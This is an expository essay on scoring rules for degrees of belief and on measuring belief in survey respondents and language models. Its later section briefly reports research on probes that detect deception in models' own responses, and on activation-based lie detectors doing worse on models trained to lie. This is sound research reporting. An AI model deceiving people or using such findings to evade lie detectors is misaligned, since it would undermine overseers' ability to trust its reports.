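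About 420 of the students answered questions about the scheme. Of these, 63.5 per cent agreed that it was important to assess certainty, but only 48.8 per cent thought certainty-based marking was fair, and 67.1 per cent wanted no penalty even for wrong answers given with high certainty. Some worried about the extra time, and others about losing marks twice, once for being wrong and once for being sure. Rashidi and colleagues also describe an Australian pilot by Schoendorfer and Emmett, whose students were positive about the method but preferred not to take exams that way.

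It is also unclear whether certainty-based marking helps students learn more. Rashidi and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Hendriks and colleagues in which using this marking in practice tests improved students' opinion of the course but not their final exam scores.

The certainty ratings are informative even when they don't affect marks. In a 2013 study summarised by Rashidi and colleagues, Curtis and colleagues classed wrong answers as misinformed if given with high confidence and uninformed if given with low confidence. Misinformed answers were more common, at 22 per cent against 8 per cent, and occurred more often on complex questions than on factual ones. Tweed and colleagues found that wrong answers given with high certainty were also more likely to be unsafe in real practice than those given with less certainty. In medicine, at least, this is a reason to penalise confident errors more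 than hesitant ones.

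## When there are several false answers

On a yes/no question, a person's degree of belief in the true answer determines her degree of belief in the false one, but when there are several false answers, it doesn't determine how much she believes each of them. Suppose Fay and Gus must choose the capital of Australia from Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. Fay has no idea and believes each answer to degree 0.25. Gus believes to degree 0.75 that the capital is Sydney and to degree 0.25 that it is Canberra. Fay is uninformed and Gus is misinformed, but they believe the true answer to the same degree.

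For a question like this, the Brier score adds up the squared errors on all the answers. Fay gets 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and Gus gets 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125. The denominator of the spherical score is now the square root of the sum of all four squared degrees of belief.

| Score | Fay | Gus |
|---|---|---|
| V-value (higher is better) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic (higher is better) | −1.39 | −1.39 |
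| Brier (lower is better) | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| Spherical (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.32 |

V-value and the logarithmic score depend only on the degree of belief in the truth, so they give the same score to someone who divides the rest of her belief evenly among the false answers and someone who puts it all on one. The Brier score also includes the square of each degree of belief in a false answer. For a given total belief in false answers, the sum of these squares is smallest when the belief is divided evenly and largest when it is all on one answer.

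Douven reports in *Scoring in Context* that supporters of the logarithmic score ask why anyone should care how people divide their belief among answers that are all wrong. With three or more answers, the logarithmic score is the only strictly proper score that ignores this division. It also guarantees that more belief in the truth earns a better score, which the Brier score doesn't. If Gus raised his degree of belief in Canberra to 0.35 and lowered his degree of belief in Sydney to 0.65, his Brier score would be 0.845, still worse than Fay's.

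Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, defends the Brier score's sensitivity to how belief is spread over false answers by separating two aims, believing truths strongly and believing falsehoods weakly. Two people might both give the truth no credence, one because she is certain of a single falsehood and the other because she spreads her belief over many. They do equally badly at believing the truth, but the second believes no falsehood strongly. An opponent can reply that both give the same total credence to falsehoods. But that total is not enough to separate the uninformed from the misinformed, who can act differently: Fay will look the answer up, while Gus may book a flight to Sydney to see Parliament.

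### The score of pure ignorance

Fay's V-value of 0.25 would be a poor result on a yes/no question, where someone with no view gets 0.5. If a person divides her belief equally among *n* answers, her V-value is 1/*n*, her logarithmic score is −ln *n*, and her Brier score is 1 − 1/*n*.

| Number of answers | V-value | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.25 | −1.39 | 0.75 |
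| 10 | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.90 |

An examiner who averages raw scores over questions with different numbers of answers therefore mixes different scales. The remedy is to measure each score from the score of ignorance. For the logarithmic score, subtracting the baseline gives ln(*np*), where *p* is the degree of belief in the truth. This is zero for someone with no view, positive if she believes the truth more than that, and negative if she believes it less. For the Brier score, a convenient version is

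relative score = 1 − (Brier score) / (1 − 1/*n*).

Someone certain of the truth scores 1, and someone ignorant scores 0. Gus scores 1 − 1.125/0.75 = −0.5, which is worse than being uninformed. On the logarithmic version he scores 0, the same as Fay. Both adjustments depend only on the number of answers, not on the beliefs anyone states, so a proper score stays proper.

The baseline also changes the implied error penalty. For the Brier score, the penalty with *n* answers is (*n* + 1)/(*n* − 1), which is 3 on a yes/no question, about 1.7 with four answers and about 1.2 with ten. For V-value it is 1/(*n* − 1), so with four answers a false conviction lowers the score only a third as much as a true one raises it. When there are many answers, someone with no view already has a low score, so being wrong can't lower it much further.

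Equal division doesn't always represent ignorance well. If the quiz added Auckland, which Fay knows is in New Zealand, her Brier score would stay at 0.75 while the baseline rose to 0.8, putting her relative score slightly above zero. She does know something about the five-answer question, but an examiner could inflate everyone's score by adding absurd answers. A question without a list of answers has no obvious baseline.

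### Ruling out a suspect

Lewis and Fallis, in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, object to the way the Brier score treats concentrated false belief. Their example is a murder with three suspects. Tom did it, but the detective's degrees of belief are 1/7 for Tom, 3/7 for Dick and 3/7 for Harry. She then finds evidence that clears Harry but doesn't bear on whether Tom or Dick did it. By Bayes' theorem, her degrees of belief become 1/4 for Tom, 3/4 for Dick and 0 for Harry.

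Her Brier score rises from (6/7)² + (3/7)² + (3/7)² = 1.102 to (3/4)² + (3/4)² = 1.125. By this measure she has moved further from the truth, although she has ruled out an innocent man and is more confident that Tom is guilty. Her squared error on Tom fell by 0.172, but her squared errors on the other two rose by 0.195 in total.

Lewis and Fallis think that any measure with this result is wrong. Their principle, Elimination, compares a person's degrees of belief before and after a change. It applies when

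- exactly one of the answers is true, and her degrees of belief add up to 1 both times
- her degree of belief in one false answer falls from above 0 to 0
- her degrees of belief in the remaining answers keep the same ratios to one another.

The principle states that, under these conditions, she has become more accurate. The argument for it is that giving up a falsehood is an improvement, and keeping the remaining answers in the same ratios is neutral, because Bayes' theorem prescribes it when the evidence doesn't favour any of them over the others. The overall change is therefore an improvement.

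The detective's case is one of many. Suppose there are *n* false hypotheses and the detective believes each of them three times as strongly as the truth. Her Brier score is then 9*n*(*n* + 1)/(3*n* + 1)². As she eliminates false hypotheses one at a time, the score gets worse, from 1.03 with ten left to 1.05 with five, 1.10 with two and 1.125 with one. It drops to 0 only when she eliminates the last. Lewis and Fallis consider this unacceptable because scientists learn largely by eliminating hypotheses and rarely eliminate every false one.

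If the detective had started with equal degrees of belief, every elimination would have improved her score. With three suspects, two of them innocent and equally suspected, eliminating an innocent man worsens her score when her degree of belief in each innocent man's guilt is more than about 2.7 times her degree of belief in the culprit's. Lewis and Fallis reply that a single piece of misleading evidence can put an open-minded investigator in that position.

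A defender of the Brier score can point out that the detective was right to expect an improvement. Given her own degrees of belief, her expected score was 0.61 before the evidence and 0.375 after it. People who reason well sometimes have bad luck, as when they suspect a fair coin is biased because it landed heads five times in a row. Lewis and Fallis answer that five heads favour a false hypothesis over the true one. The evidence about Harry favoured neither Dick nor Tom, so they can't see how it could have misled her.

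### Scoring every claim separately

The logarithmic score satisfies Elimination, because eliminating a false answer always raises the degree of belief in the truth. So does the spherical score, which depends only on the ratios between the degree of belief in the true answer and the degrees of belief in the others. If the detective believes each false answer *k* times as strongly as the true one, where *k* can differ between answers, her spherical score is 1 divided by the square root of 1 + the sum of all the *k*². Eliminating an answer removes a term from the sum and leaves the other terms unchanged, so the score goes up.

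However, these versions of the two scores assume that degrees of belief add up to 1. A detective who was certain that Tom was guilty, that Dick was and that Harry was would get a perfect logarithmic score. Philosophers who use accuracy to argue that degrees of belief should be coherent therefore usually score every claim as a separate yes/no question and add up the results.

Lewis and Fallis show that the logarithmic and spherical scores then violate Elimination too. Treated as penalties, the detective's three spherical scores add up to 1.24 before she clears Harry and 1.37 afterwards. The logarithmic score handles her case correctly, but it fails for someone whose degrees of belief go from 1/13, 6/13 and 6/13 to 1/7, 6/7 and 0. That person's penalty rises from 3.80 to 3.89, because it now includes a penalty for believing a falsehood to degree 6/7.

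The problem affects every continuous, strictly proper score that adds up over claims and treats truth and falsehood alike. Write *s*(*q*) for the penalty for believing a false claim to degree *q*. A person with a degree of belief of 1/2 must expect to do worse by claiming certainty, so

*s*(1) + *s*(0) > 2*s*(1/2).

Now take someone who gives the truth no credence and divides her belief equally between two falsehoods. If she moves it all to one of them, her penalty for the falsehoods rises from 2*s*(1/2) to *s*(1) + *s*(0). Suppose instead that she gave the truth a tiny degree of belief at the start and then eliminated one falsehood. Because the score is continuous, her penalty would still rise, while Elimination requires it to fall. (Lewis and Fallis amend the principle so that nothing changes when the truth has no credence at all.)

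They conclude that nobody has yet found a score that can justify both coherent degrees of belief and revision by Bayes' theorem. The proof does not rule out scores that treat truth and falsehood differently, but these lack a symmetry that many people find natural.

### Cases from the history of science

In *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024) look for real counterexamples, because invented cases about murder suspects, with convenient fractions, may seem too artificial to count against a widely used measure. In each case they imagine a well-informed scientist of the time, assign that scientist degrees of belief in three hypotheses, and calculate the Brier score before and after an experiment ruled one out.

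| Experiment | True hypothesis | False but surviving | False and eliminated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey on blood, early 1600s | the liver serves digestion: 0.33 → 0.50 | it is the seat of the emotions: 0.33 → 0.50 | it continuously makes blood: 0.33 → 0 | 0.67 → 0.50 |
| Semmelweis on childbed fever, 1840s | microbes cause it: 0.01 → 0.05 | particles from corpses cause it: 0.19 → 0.95 | bad air causes it: 0.80 → 0 | 1.66 → 1.81 |
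| Foucault on the speed of light in water, 1850 | photons: 0.04 → 0.05 | Huygens's waves: 0.76 → 0.95 | Newton's particles: 0.20 → 0 | 1.54 → 1.81 |
| Michelson and Morley on the ether, 1887 | there is no ether: 0.04 → 0.08 | the Earth drags it along: 0.48 → 0.92 | the Earth moves through it: 0.48 → 0 | 1.38 → 1.69 |

Only Harvey's experiment improved the Brier score. The others made scientists more confident of a hypothesis that turned out to be false, while the true one still seemed very unlikely. Lewis and colleagues think this happens all the time in science. They infer that either the Brier score doesn't measure accuracy, or accuracy isn't the only thing that makes beliefs better as beliefs.

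The starting numbers are guesses about what an imaginary scientist would have believed. The guesswork matters less because the counterexamples cover a wide range of starting points, and modest changes to the figures for Foucault or for Michelson and Morley do not change the result.

Another counterexample depends on rounding. It concerns studies in the late 1990s that found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism. The scientist starts at 0.45 for the truth (environmental causes other than the vaccine), 0.5 for purely genetic causes and 0.05 for the vaccine. Lewis and colleagues report that the score worsens from 0.555 to 0.562, but they rounded the final degrees of belief to 0.47 and 0.53. Without rounding, the score improves slightly, to 0.554. The counterexample would work if the scientist started at 0.43 for the truth and 0.52 for genetic causes instead.

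The example was meant to answer the objection that the scientists in the other cases end up nearly certain of something false. A case with eleven hypotheses answers it better. The true hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.095, nine false ones with 0.1 each, and a tenth false one with 0.005. Eliminating the tenth worsens the Brier score from 0.90905 to 0.90907, although no false hypothesis ends up much above 0.1. But the change is so small that it is hard to have a firm intuition that the score should not have worsened.

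### Ratios or differences?

Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, questions whether keeping the same ratios is neutral. Clearing Harry multiplied the detective's degrees of belief in Tom and in Dick by 7/4, but this raised her degree of belief in Tom by only 0.11 and in Dick by 0.32. If differences matter rather than ratios, the change favoured Dick, a false answer.

Park's alternative principle requires that a person not become less accurate if no false answer gains more, in absolute terms, than the true one. The Brier score satisfies it. Let *d* be the change in the degree of belief in each answer, with *d*ₜ the change for the true one. The change in the Brier score is

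−2*d*ₜ + the sum of *d* × (old degree of belief + new degree of belief) over all the answers.

The old degrees of belief add up to 1, and so do the new ones. If no *d* is larger than *d*ₜ, the sum can't exceed 2*d*ₜ, so the penalty can't rise. The spherical score fails this test. If the first answer is true and someone's degrees of belief change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.75, 0.25 and 0, her spherical score falls from 0.953 to 0.949.

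Park argues that ratios lead to odd results, using the example of a card drawn from a shuffled pack and a lottery held only if the card is a heart. The true answer is "the card is a heart and your ticket wins". You learn that the card isn't black, which doubles your degree of belief in every remaining answer. If the ticket has a 1 in 2 chance, your Brier score improves from 1.094 to 0.875. If it has a 1 in 100 chance, the score worsens from 1.369 to 1.485. Park thinks a measure should be sensitive to how informative the true answer is, and a measure that satisfies the ratio principle can't be in this case.

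This shows that Elimination isn't the only reasonable way to express the idea that good evidence improves beliefs. But the difference principle also has an awkward consequence. The evidence that cleared Harry was equally likely whether Tom or Dick was guilty, so it seems strange to say that it favoured Dick. A better reply may be that evidence that is neutral between two answers can still affect accuracy, because it can leave a person closer to certainty about the wrong one.

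### When some false answers are closer to the truth

Dunn has a different objection to Elimination, which is that it ignores truthlikeness (also called verisimilitude). Suppose that three claims, A, B and C, are all true. Someone believes to degree 0.8 that only A is false and to degree 0.19 that only A is true, with most of the remainder spread over other combinations. She then learns that A is true. Her belief in A rises from 0.2 to 1, but her beliefs in B and C both fall from about 0.81 to 0.03. Although she has eliminated a falsehood and kept the ratios between her degrees of belief in the remaining possibilities, Dunn calls this "a bad trade".

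The ordinary Brier score over the eight combinations happens to match his judgment here, but for the wrong reason. If B had been false and A and C true, the same evidence would have raised her degree of belief in A from 0.2 to 1 and in B's falsehood from 0.19 to about 0.96, while lowering her degree of belief in C. Her beliefs would seem to have improved overall, but the score would be exactly the same as before, because it depends on the probabilities and not on what the answers have in common.

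Dunn therefore scores individual claims and gives some of them more weight:

total = the sum of (weight of the claim) × (score for the claim).

If A, B and C and their negations get most of the weight, the total gives the verdict he wants in both cases. Every weight must be above zero. Otherwise a person could believe anything about the claims with zero weight without affecting her score, and the score would no longer be strictly proper. Giving every combination of claims equal weight wouldn't work either, because a completely mistaken answer can agree with the truth on as many compound claims as a half-right one. For example, if A and B are both true, the answer "neither" is still right that A and B have the same truth value.

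The weights depend on people's interests, as V-value does. In Dunn's example, it turns out to be both rainy and windy. A forecaster had given 0.1 to rain with wind, and 0.3 each to rain alone, wind alone and neither. She then rules out "neither", and her degrees of belief in rain and in wind both rise from 0.4 to 0.57. This is an improvement if she cares about each of rain and wind, but not if she mainly wants to avoid predicting one without the other.

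Weighting explains some of the historical cases but not others. Semmelweis was right that doctors' hands carried childbed fever but wrong about what was on them. When Lewis and colleagues put all the weight on these two questions, the Brier score improves from 3.26 to 1.96. For Foucault's experiment, the two questions are whether light comes in discrete units and whether it obeys a wave equation. Newton and Huygens each got one right, but the score still worsens, from 1.31 to 1.90. The method doesn't apply to Michelson and Morley, because if there is no ether, whether the Earth drags it along doesn't arise as a question. It doesn't help with the murder either, since Dick's guilt is no closer to the truth than Harry's.

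### Can a proper score respect closeness?

A more direct method would penalise belief in each false answer according to its distance from the truth. Douven tries this with an example in which three teachers predict a student's grade and the true grade is C.

| Teacher | A | B | C | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.185 |
| Emma | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.305 |
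| Frank | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.225 |

David seems to have done best, because his main error was only one grade off. But all three get the same logarithmic score, and the ordinary Brier score ranks Frank first, with David and Emma tied behind him.

Distance weights would fix this, but they have to change with the true answer, because an A is far from the truth if the student gets a C and close to it if she gets a B. Douven proves that squared-error scores with such weights are improper. With one set of weights, David could expect a better score by changing his degrees of belief to 0.146, 0.548 and 0.306. If he kept adjusting them, he would end at 0.083, 0.833 and 0.083, and so would Emma and Frank, whatever they had believed at first. Dunn's weights avoid the problem because they stay the same whichever answer is true.

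For answers that have a natural order, the ranked probability score in the last column of the table is both sensitive to distance and strictly proper. It replaces the question "which grade?" with two yes/no questions, "an A?" and "at least a B?", and averages the squared errors. David's degree of belief in "yes" is 0.1 for the first question and 0.6 for the second. The correct answer to both is no, so his score is (0.1² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.185. Lower scores are better, and the score ranks the three teachers in the intuitive order.

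Oddie found that propriety is incompatible with a principle Dunn calls Proximity. Under this principle, a person must not become less accurate if she moves all her belief in false answers to a false answer closest to the truth.

Dunn rejects Proximity. Suppose it will be both rainy and windy, and a forecaster divides her belief equally among rain alone, wind alone and neither. If she becomes certain of rain alone, her degree of belief in rain rises from 1/3 to 1, but her belief in wind falls to 0. Her Brier score, weighted for rain and wind, worsens from 0.89 to 1. That seems a reasonable penalty for complete confidence in something false. The result is similar in the grades example. If the true grade is a B, moving from an even split between A and C to certainty of an A worsens the ranked probability score from 0.25 to 0.5.

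Schoenfield, in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, also argues against Oddie that a proper measure can value closeness. As *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy* explains, she replaces his requirement with a weaker one, that beliefs closer to the truth be more accurate when all else is equal. Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, likewise defends combining the two ideas. Oddie's result rules out a proper score that always puts closeness first, but an examiner who also worries about misplaced confidence has no reason to want one.

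### How much should concentration count?

After clearing Harry, the detective believes the truth to degree 0.25 and a single falsehood to degree 0.75. Gus does too, so both have a Brier score of 1.125. The score identifies Gus as misinformed because 0.75 in Sydney scores worse than an even spread. The detective's 0.75 in Dick incurs the same penalty, so clearing Harry makes the detective's score worse.

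That verdict has some merit. Suppose she accuses anyone whose guilt she believes to a degree above 2/3. She would have accused nobody before she cleared Harry, and now she would accuse an innocent man. But she is also closer to solving the case, because one more piece of evidence, clearing Dick, would leave only Tom.

Lewis and Fallis accept for the sake of argument that concentration can make beliefs worse. If the detective had moved all her suspicion of Harry to Dick and left Tom at 1/7, she would clearly have lost accuracy. The disagreement is about how far her belief in Tom must rise to make up for this. Once Harry is ruled out, it needn't rise above 1/7, or 0.143, under the logarithmic score. It must reach 0.191 under the spherical score and 0.258 under the Brier score. Bayes' theorem raises it to 0.25, just short of the Brier threshold. Dunn thinks such differences between scores are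 a matter of degree, and he doesn't argue for one proper score over the others.

On a single question with coherent beliefs, the spherical score meets both demands, since it ranks Fay above Gus and never lowers someone's score for ruling out a falsehood. But it gives 0 to anyone who has no credence in the truth, whether she is certain of one falsehood or divided among ten. The Brier score distinguishes those two people. An examiner who mainly wants to find the misinformed therefore has good reason to keep the Brier score, and can report the degree of belief in the truth beside it to show progress like the detective's.

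## How degrees of belief are measured in people and in language models

In the detective example, her degree of belief that Tom was guilty was given as 1/7. In real cases, researchers have to measure a degree of belief before they can score it. People can say how sure they are, though they may claim more certainty than they have. Researchers can ask a language model the same question or inspect the probabilities it computes, but these methods can give very different numbers for the same answer.

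### Asking people how sure they are

Kuklinski and colleagues based their distinction between the misinformed and the uninformed mainly on a telephone survey about welfare, with 1,160 respondents in Illinois. They randomly assigned about 300 people to each of three groups. Interviewers told the first group six facts about welfare, under the pretext of asking whether they had heard them. The second group took a multiple-choice quiz on the same facts, and the third received neither the facts nor the quiz. All three groups then answered the same questions about welfare policy, such as whether they supported a two-year limit on payments.

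After each quiz question, the interviewer asked how confident the respondent was, with four possible replies from "very confident" to "not at all confident". Respondents did best on the share of welfare families who were African-American, but two-thirds of those who answered that question were wrong. On welfare's share of the federal budget, which was about 1 per cent, 90 per cent were wrong. Only 3 per cent of respondents got more than half of the six facts right. Even so, on every question, a majority felt very or fairly confident.

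On five of the six questions, the people furthest from the truth were the most confident. Among people who correctly said that 7 per cent of American families were on welfare, 47 per cent were very or fairly confident, compared with 74 per cent of those who put the figure at 25 per cent. Among those who knew that the average family received about $6,000 a year, 54 per cent were confident, compared with 77 per cent of those who said $18,000. On the sixth question, about the budget, people with the right answer were slightly more confident.

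The group that heard the facts held much the same policy views as the group that heard nothing. Kuklinski and colleagues take this to mean that people resist facts. But in a smaller follow-up with university students, a blunter correction did change views. Each student estimated welfare's share of the budget and said what the share ought to be. Those who then heard the true figure supported welfare spending more than those who didn't. The analysis covered only 66 students and nobody checked whether the effect lasted, but if one sentence can change a belief, it wasn't held very firmly.

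### Convictions or guesses?

A respondent can say "fairly confident" without giving a number or risking anything. Later researchers therefore asked how many wrong survey answers reflect real convictions.

*Misinformed About the Affordable Care Act?* (Pasek, Sood and Krosnick, 2015) surveyed two representative samples of American adults about the 2010 health-care law and counted a wrong answer as a misperception only if the respondent was confident of it. Most respondents were unsure what the law contained, and confident wrong answers were far less common than wrong answers overall. Confident wrong answers were most common on points about which politicians and other prominent people had persistently made false claims.

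Asking about certainty also reduces the number of people who count as informed. KFF Health News' *Those Who Like The Health Law* describes a survey by Krosnick and colleagues in which 52 per cent of respondents knew with high certainty that parents could keep children under 26 on their health insurance. For every other provision, the figure was below 40 per cent.

*Misinformed?*, a dissertation at Duke University, estimates that misperceptions reported in surveys are four times as likely to be uncertain guesses as firm beliefs. It also finds that people who are unsure tend to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. This tendency may explain some of the errors in the Illinois survey, since 1 per cent of the budget and 7 per cent of families are both small. It doesn't explain why the people who overestimated most were so confident.

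In *Measuring Misperceptions?*, Graham (2023) tested how firm such beliefs are by asking the same people the same questions again weeks or months later. He measured a belief's stability as the person's degree of belief, the second time, in the answer they chose the first time. This is their new level of certainty if they choose the same answer again, and 1 minus that level if they switch. One Republican was 87 per cent sure that Barack Obama had never released his birth certificate, reasoning that the argument over his birthplace would otherwise have ended. A year later, this person was 75 per cent sure that Obama had released it, which gives a stability of 0.25.

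In two surveys on political controversies, people who answered correctly had an average certainty of 0.85 in their answer, and 0.79 in the same answer when asked again. Among people who answered incorrectly, average certainty fell from 0.74 to 0.55, only slightly above chance (0.5). Graham then looked only at people who had claimed to be 100 per cent certain. When they were asked again about disputed questions on science and COVID-19, their average certainty in their original answer was 0.93 if it was right and 0.77 if it was wrong.

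Some decline is inevitable because people who start at 1 can only move down, but those who were right moved much less. Graham concludes that most people who claim to be certain of a falsehood are making a "miseducated" guess. They have no settled belief, but what comes to mind when they hear the question leads them to the wrong answer.

The results differ between questions. People who denied that the planet had warmed over the past century gave that answer an average probability below 0.5 when asked again, so on average they leaned towards the truth the second time. On a question about the budget of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, right answers were less stable than wrong ones, so not everyone who answered correctly knew the answer.

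People might also learn something between two surveys, or repeat a false claim to show loyalty to their party. To check for this, Graham offered bets within a single survey. A respondent chose between a ticket that won a prize if her answer was right and one that won the same prize with a known chance, such as 8 in 10. Someone who prefers her own answer to an 8 in 10 chance but not to a 9 in 10 chance has a degree of belief between 0.8 and 0.9. Because the prize is always the same, her attitude to risk doesn't affect her choice, as it might if she were paid by Brier score. Among people who had claimed complete certainty in a falsehood that suited their party, bets implied an average degree of belief of 0.78 in it.

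On a yes/no question, someone who believes a falsehood to degree 0.75 has a Brier score of 0.56, compared with 1 for someone certain of it and 0.25 for someone with no view. The typical respondent in Graham's surveys who claims to be certain and is wrong therefore scores worse than an uninformed one, but by much less than their claimed certainty would imply. The average of about 0.75 may also combine a minority of steadfast believers with many people who waver.

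Part of the problem is that people don't know how to use a certainty scale. Graham gave some respondents a 60-to-90-second exercise. They read four short stories about someone answering a question on petrol prices, guessed how sure that person was, and learned which level of certainty was appropriate. The exercise made wrong answers about 40 per cent more stable. Students under certainty-based marking get far more practice than this.

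In *Experimental Measurement of Misperception in Political Beliefs*, Carlson and Hill asked people to judge how randomly chosen survey respondents had voted in the 2016 presidential election. They had people report their beliefs as probabilities rather than on a verbal scale, and paid them small sums to encourage accuracy.

Researchers should also distinguish confidence in a particular answer from confidence in one's overall knowledge. Bergeron-Boutin and Chassé, in *Do Citizens Know What They Don't Know?*, asked 700 Americans to rate their own political knowledge, some before a ten-question quiz and some after it. Moderately knowledgeable people rated themselves lower if they had just taken the quiz, but people who knew little remained fairly confident even after doing badly. The sample came from an online marketplace for small jobs and was much better educated than the public, so the size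 of the effect may differ in the general population.

### What "probably" means in numbers

People usually express uncertainty in words, but scoring requires a number. When someone says rain is likely and it rains, her squared error is 0.16 if the examiner reads "likely" as 0.6, but 0.04 if he reads it as 0.8.

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked 94 people to translate 14 phrases, such as "likely", into probabilities. Each question described what an invented speaker believed, for example that her boss "likely" had two pets, and asked how probable the speaker thought it was. The statements were about strangers' lives so that participants' own knowledge wouldn't interfere.

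As a group, people put the phrases in a sensible order, from "very unlikely" to "almost certain", but they disagreed about the numbers. They chose numbers in steps of five percentage points, and the most common choice for a phrase accounted for only 27.6 per cent of responses on average. A typical person's number matched 17.6 per cent of the group's responses.

Belem and colleagues then gave the same task to ten language models. Seven matched the group better than individual people did, including Google's Gemini, at 25.4 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-4, at 24.4 per cent. The models varied less than people and mostly kept to the popular numbers. Two small models did badly and didn't reproduce the order of the phrases.

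The models did worse on statements they could classify as true or false. Belem and colleagues used true and false statements about general knowledge, such as the capital of Peru, and again asked how probable the speaker thought each one was. The answer should depend only on the phrase the speaker used, but the six best models' answers averaged 7 percentage points lower for false statements, a much larger difference than people showed. On a further 400 statements about science, nine of the ten models had a gap of about 6 to 17 points.

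This bias would inflate everyone's scores if an examiner used such a model to turn people's phrases into numbers. The model would give "likely" a higher number when the statement is true and a lower one when it is false, so both numbers would be closer to the truth than the speaker's real degree of belief. The ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less biased, but an examiner can avoid the problem by hiding the statement from whoever translates the phrase.

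### Five ways to read a language model

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. Researchers have several ways of measuring a model's degree of belief. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) tried four of the five described here.

The most direct way to measure a language model's degree of belief in an answer is to read off the probability it gives that answer. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, this is the probability that the next token begins the word "Canberra". But this probability measures how likely a piece of text is, which can differ from the degree of belief because the same answer can be worded in many ways. A model that usually begins its replies with "The capital is" will give "Canberra" a low probability as the first word, even if it almost never names another city.

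Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, get around this by asking a yes/no question, "Is it the case that *p*?", and adding up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing and all the ways of disagreeing. The model's degree of belief in *p* is then

P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree)).

Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.48, other ways of agreeing 0.12, and "no" and its equivalents 0.15. The remaining 0.25 goes to replies that avoid the question. The degree of belief is the probability of agreeing divided by the combined probability of agreeing and disagreeing, or 0.60/0.75 = 0.8. Without this division, evasive replies would look like doubt. Counting only "yes" and "no" is easier, and Hofweber and colleagues suggest it as an approximation. They leave out replies such as "I'm quite sure that *p*" so that they can ask whether a model's expressions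 of certainty match its degree of belief.

The numbers for a claim and its negation come from separate questions, so the formula doesn't ensure that they add up to 1. A model may therefore be incoherent, like Jack with his 0.8 and 0.4.

A cruder method averages token probabilities over a whole response. Asad and colleagues did this for everything a model wrote, including its reasoning. The average also reflects how predictable the grammar and word choice are, which has little to do with whether the answer is true.

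A researcher can instead ask the model how confident it is, in words or numbers. This requires no access to the model's internal probabilities, which many companies don't fully disclose. According to Asad and colleagues, a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence works better than token probabilities in some settings. But a stated number is also text the model generated, and it depends on the question and the instructions. Doubt expressed in ordinary prose may be less informative. Belem and colleagues cite Yona and colleagues, who found only a weak correlation between models' internal uncertainty and the uncertain phrases they use.

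Another approach is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. Models usually choose among likely tokens partly at random, so the answers vary. If 16 answers out of 20 name Canberra, the degree of belief is 0.8. Differently worded answers can count as the same if they share a meaning, and Farquhar and colleagues (2024) use the spread of meanings to detect made-up answers. Agreement measures consistency, so a model that always answers "Sydney" gets 1 for Sydney. Repeated asking resembles Graham's method of asking people twice, but a person may think about the question or forget her first answer in between, whereas each repetition in a fresh conversation draws on the same probabilities.

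In the fourth method, the model judges an answer it has already given. The researcher shows it the question and the answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and records the probability it assigns to "True". This separates the truth of the answer from its wording, since "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" should get the same verdict. It can also reveal low confidence in an answer that the model gave for lack of a better one. However, the verdict may depend on how plausible the finished answer looks.

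The fifth method uses activations, the numbers that a model's layers compute as it processes text. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict known labels, such as whether a statement is true or false, from the activations alone. Asad and colleagues used probes to look for signs that a model could recognise deception in its own responses. The probes had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.96. AUC is the probability that a measure ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

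Even a good probe shows only that the activations contain some information, not that the model uses it. Asad and colleagues found no evidence that the signal was active while the model was writing its response. Probes may also fail in new conditions. A 2026 study by Cooney and colleagues, which Asad and colleagues cite, found that lie detectors based on activations and on token probabilities did much worse on models trained to lie than on models only told to lie.

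### Is any of these numbers a belief?

If language models know things, they have beliefs, because knowing something implies believing it. Many models can output the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", but Hofweber and colleagues argue that this doesn't establish knowledge, because something can carry information without knowing anything. A dictionary doesn't know the meanings of words, and snow doesn't know which animals have passed, even though a walker can tell from the tracks.

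Whether a language model's internal states represent the world is disputed. If we assume for the sake of argument that they do, we can ask whether any of them are beliefs. Beliefs differ from other representations in that a belief is defective if it is false. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not.

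This is a problem for a model trained only to predict text, because its internal states work properly if they help predict the next token. Such a model might even contain a simplified, false picture of the world that predicts text better than a true one would. That picture would be false but not defective, so by this standard it wouldn't consist of beliefs.

Hofweber and colleagues conclude that models trained only to predict text don't generally have beliefs, but that models might well have them after certain kinds of further training. Most chatbots have gone through a second stage of training, in which people rate their responses and developers adjust the model to earn higher ratings. If the raters reward truthful responses, being true becomes part of what the model's internal states are for. Connecting a model to the world through a camera might have the same effect, as might training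 it on texts chosen because they are true.

Raters reward what they think is true, which may be false. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge this objection and point out that human perception raises a similar problem, because it shows people how things appear, which may not be how they are. The comparison is limited, because a person who misjudges a step stumbles, whereas a model that repeats its raters' mistakes gets a good rating.

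Even if a model has beliefs, the five numbers may not measure their strength. In people, a strong belief is harder to give up than a weak one when new evidence or another belief conflicts with it, and Hofweber and colleagues expect the same of a model's degrees of belief. We can test this by checking whether the same counterevidence usually shifts a claim the model gives 0.6 more easily than one it gives 0.95. A number that failed this test might still predict which answers were right, but it would be odd to call it a degree of belief.

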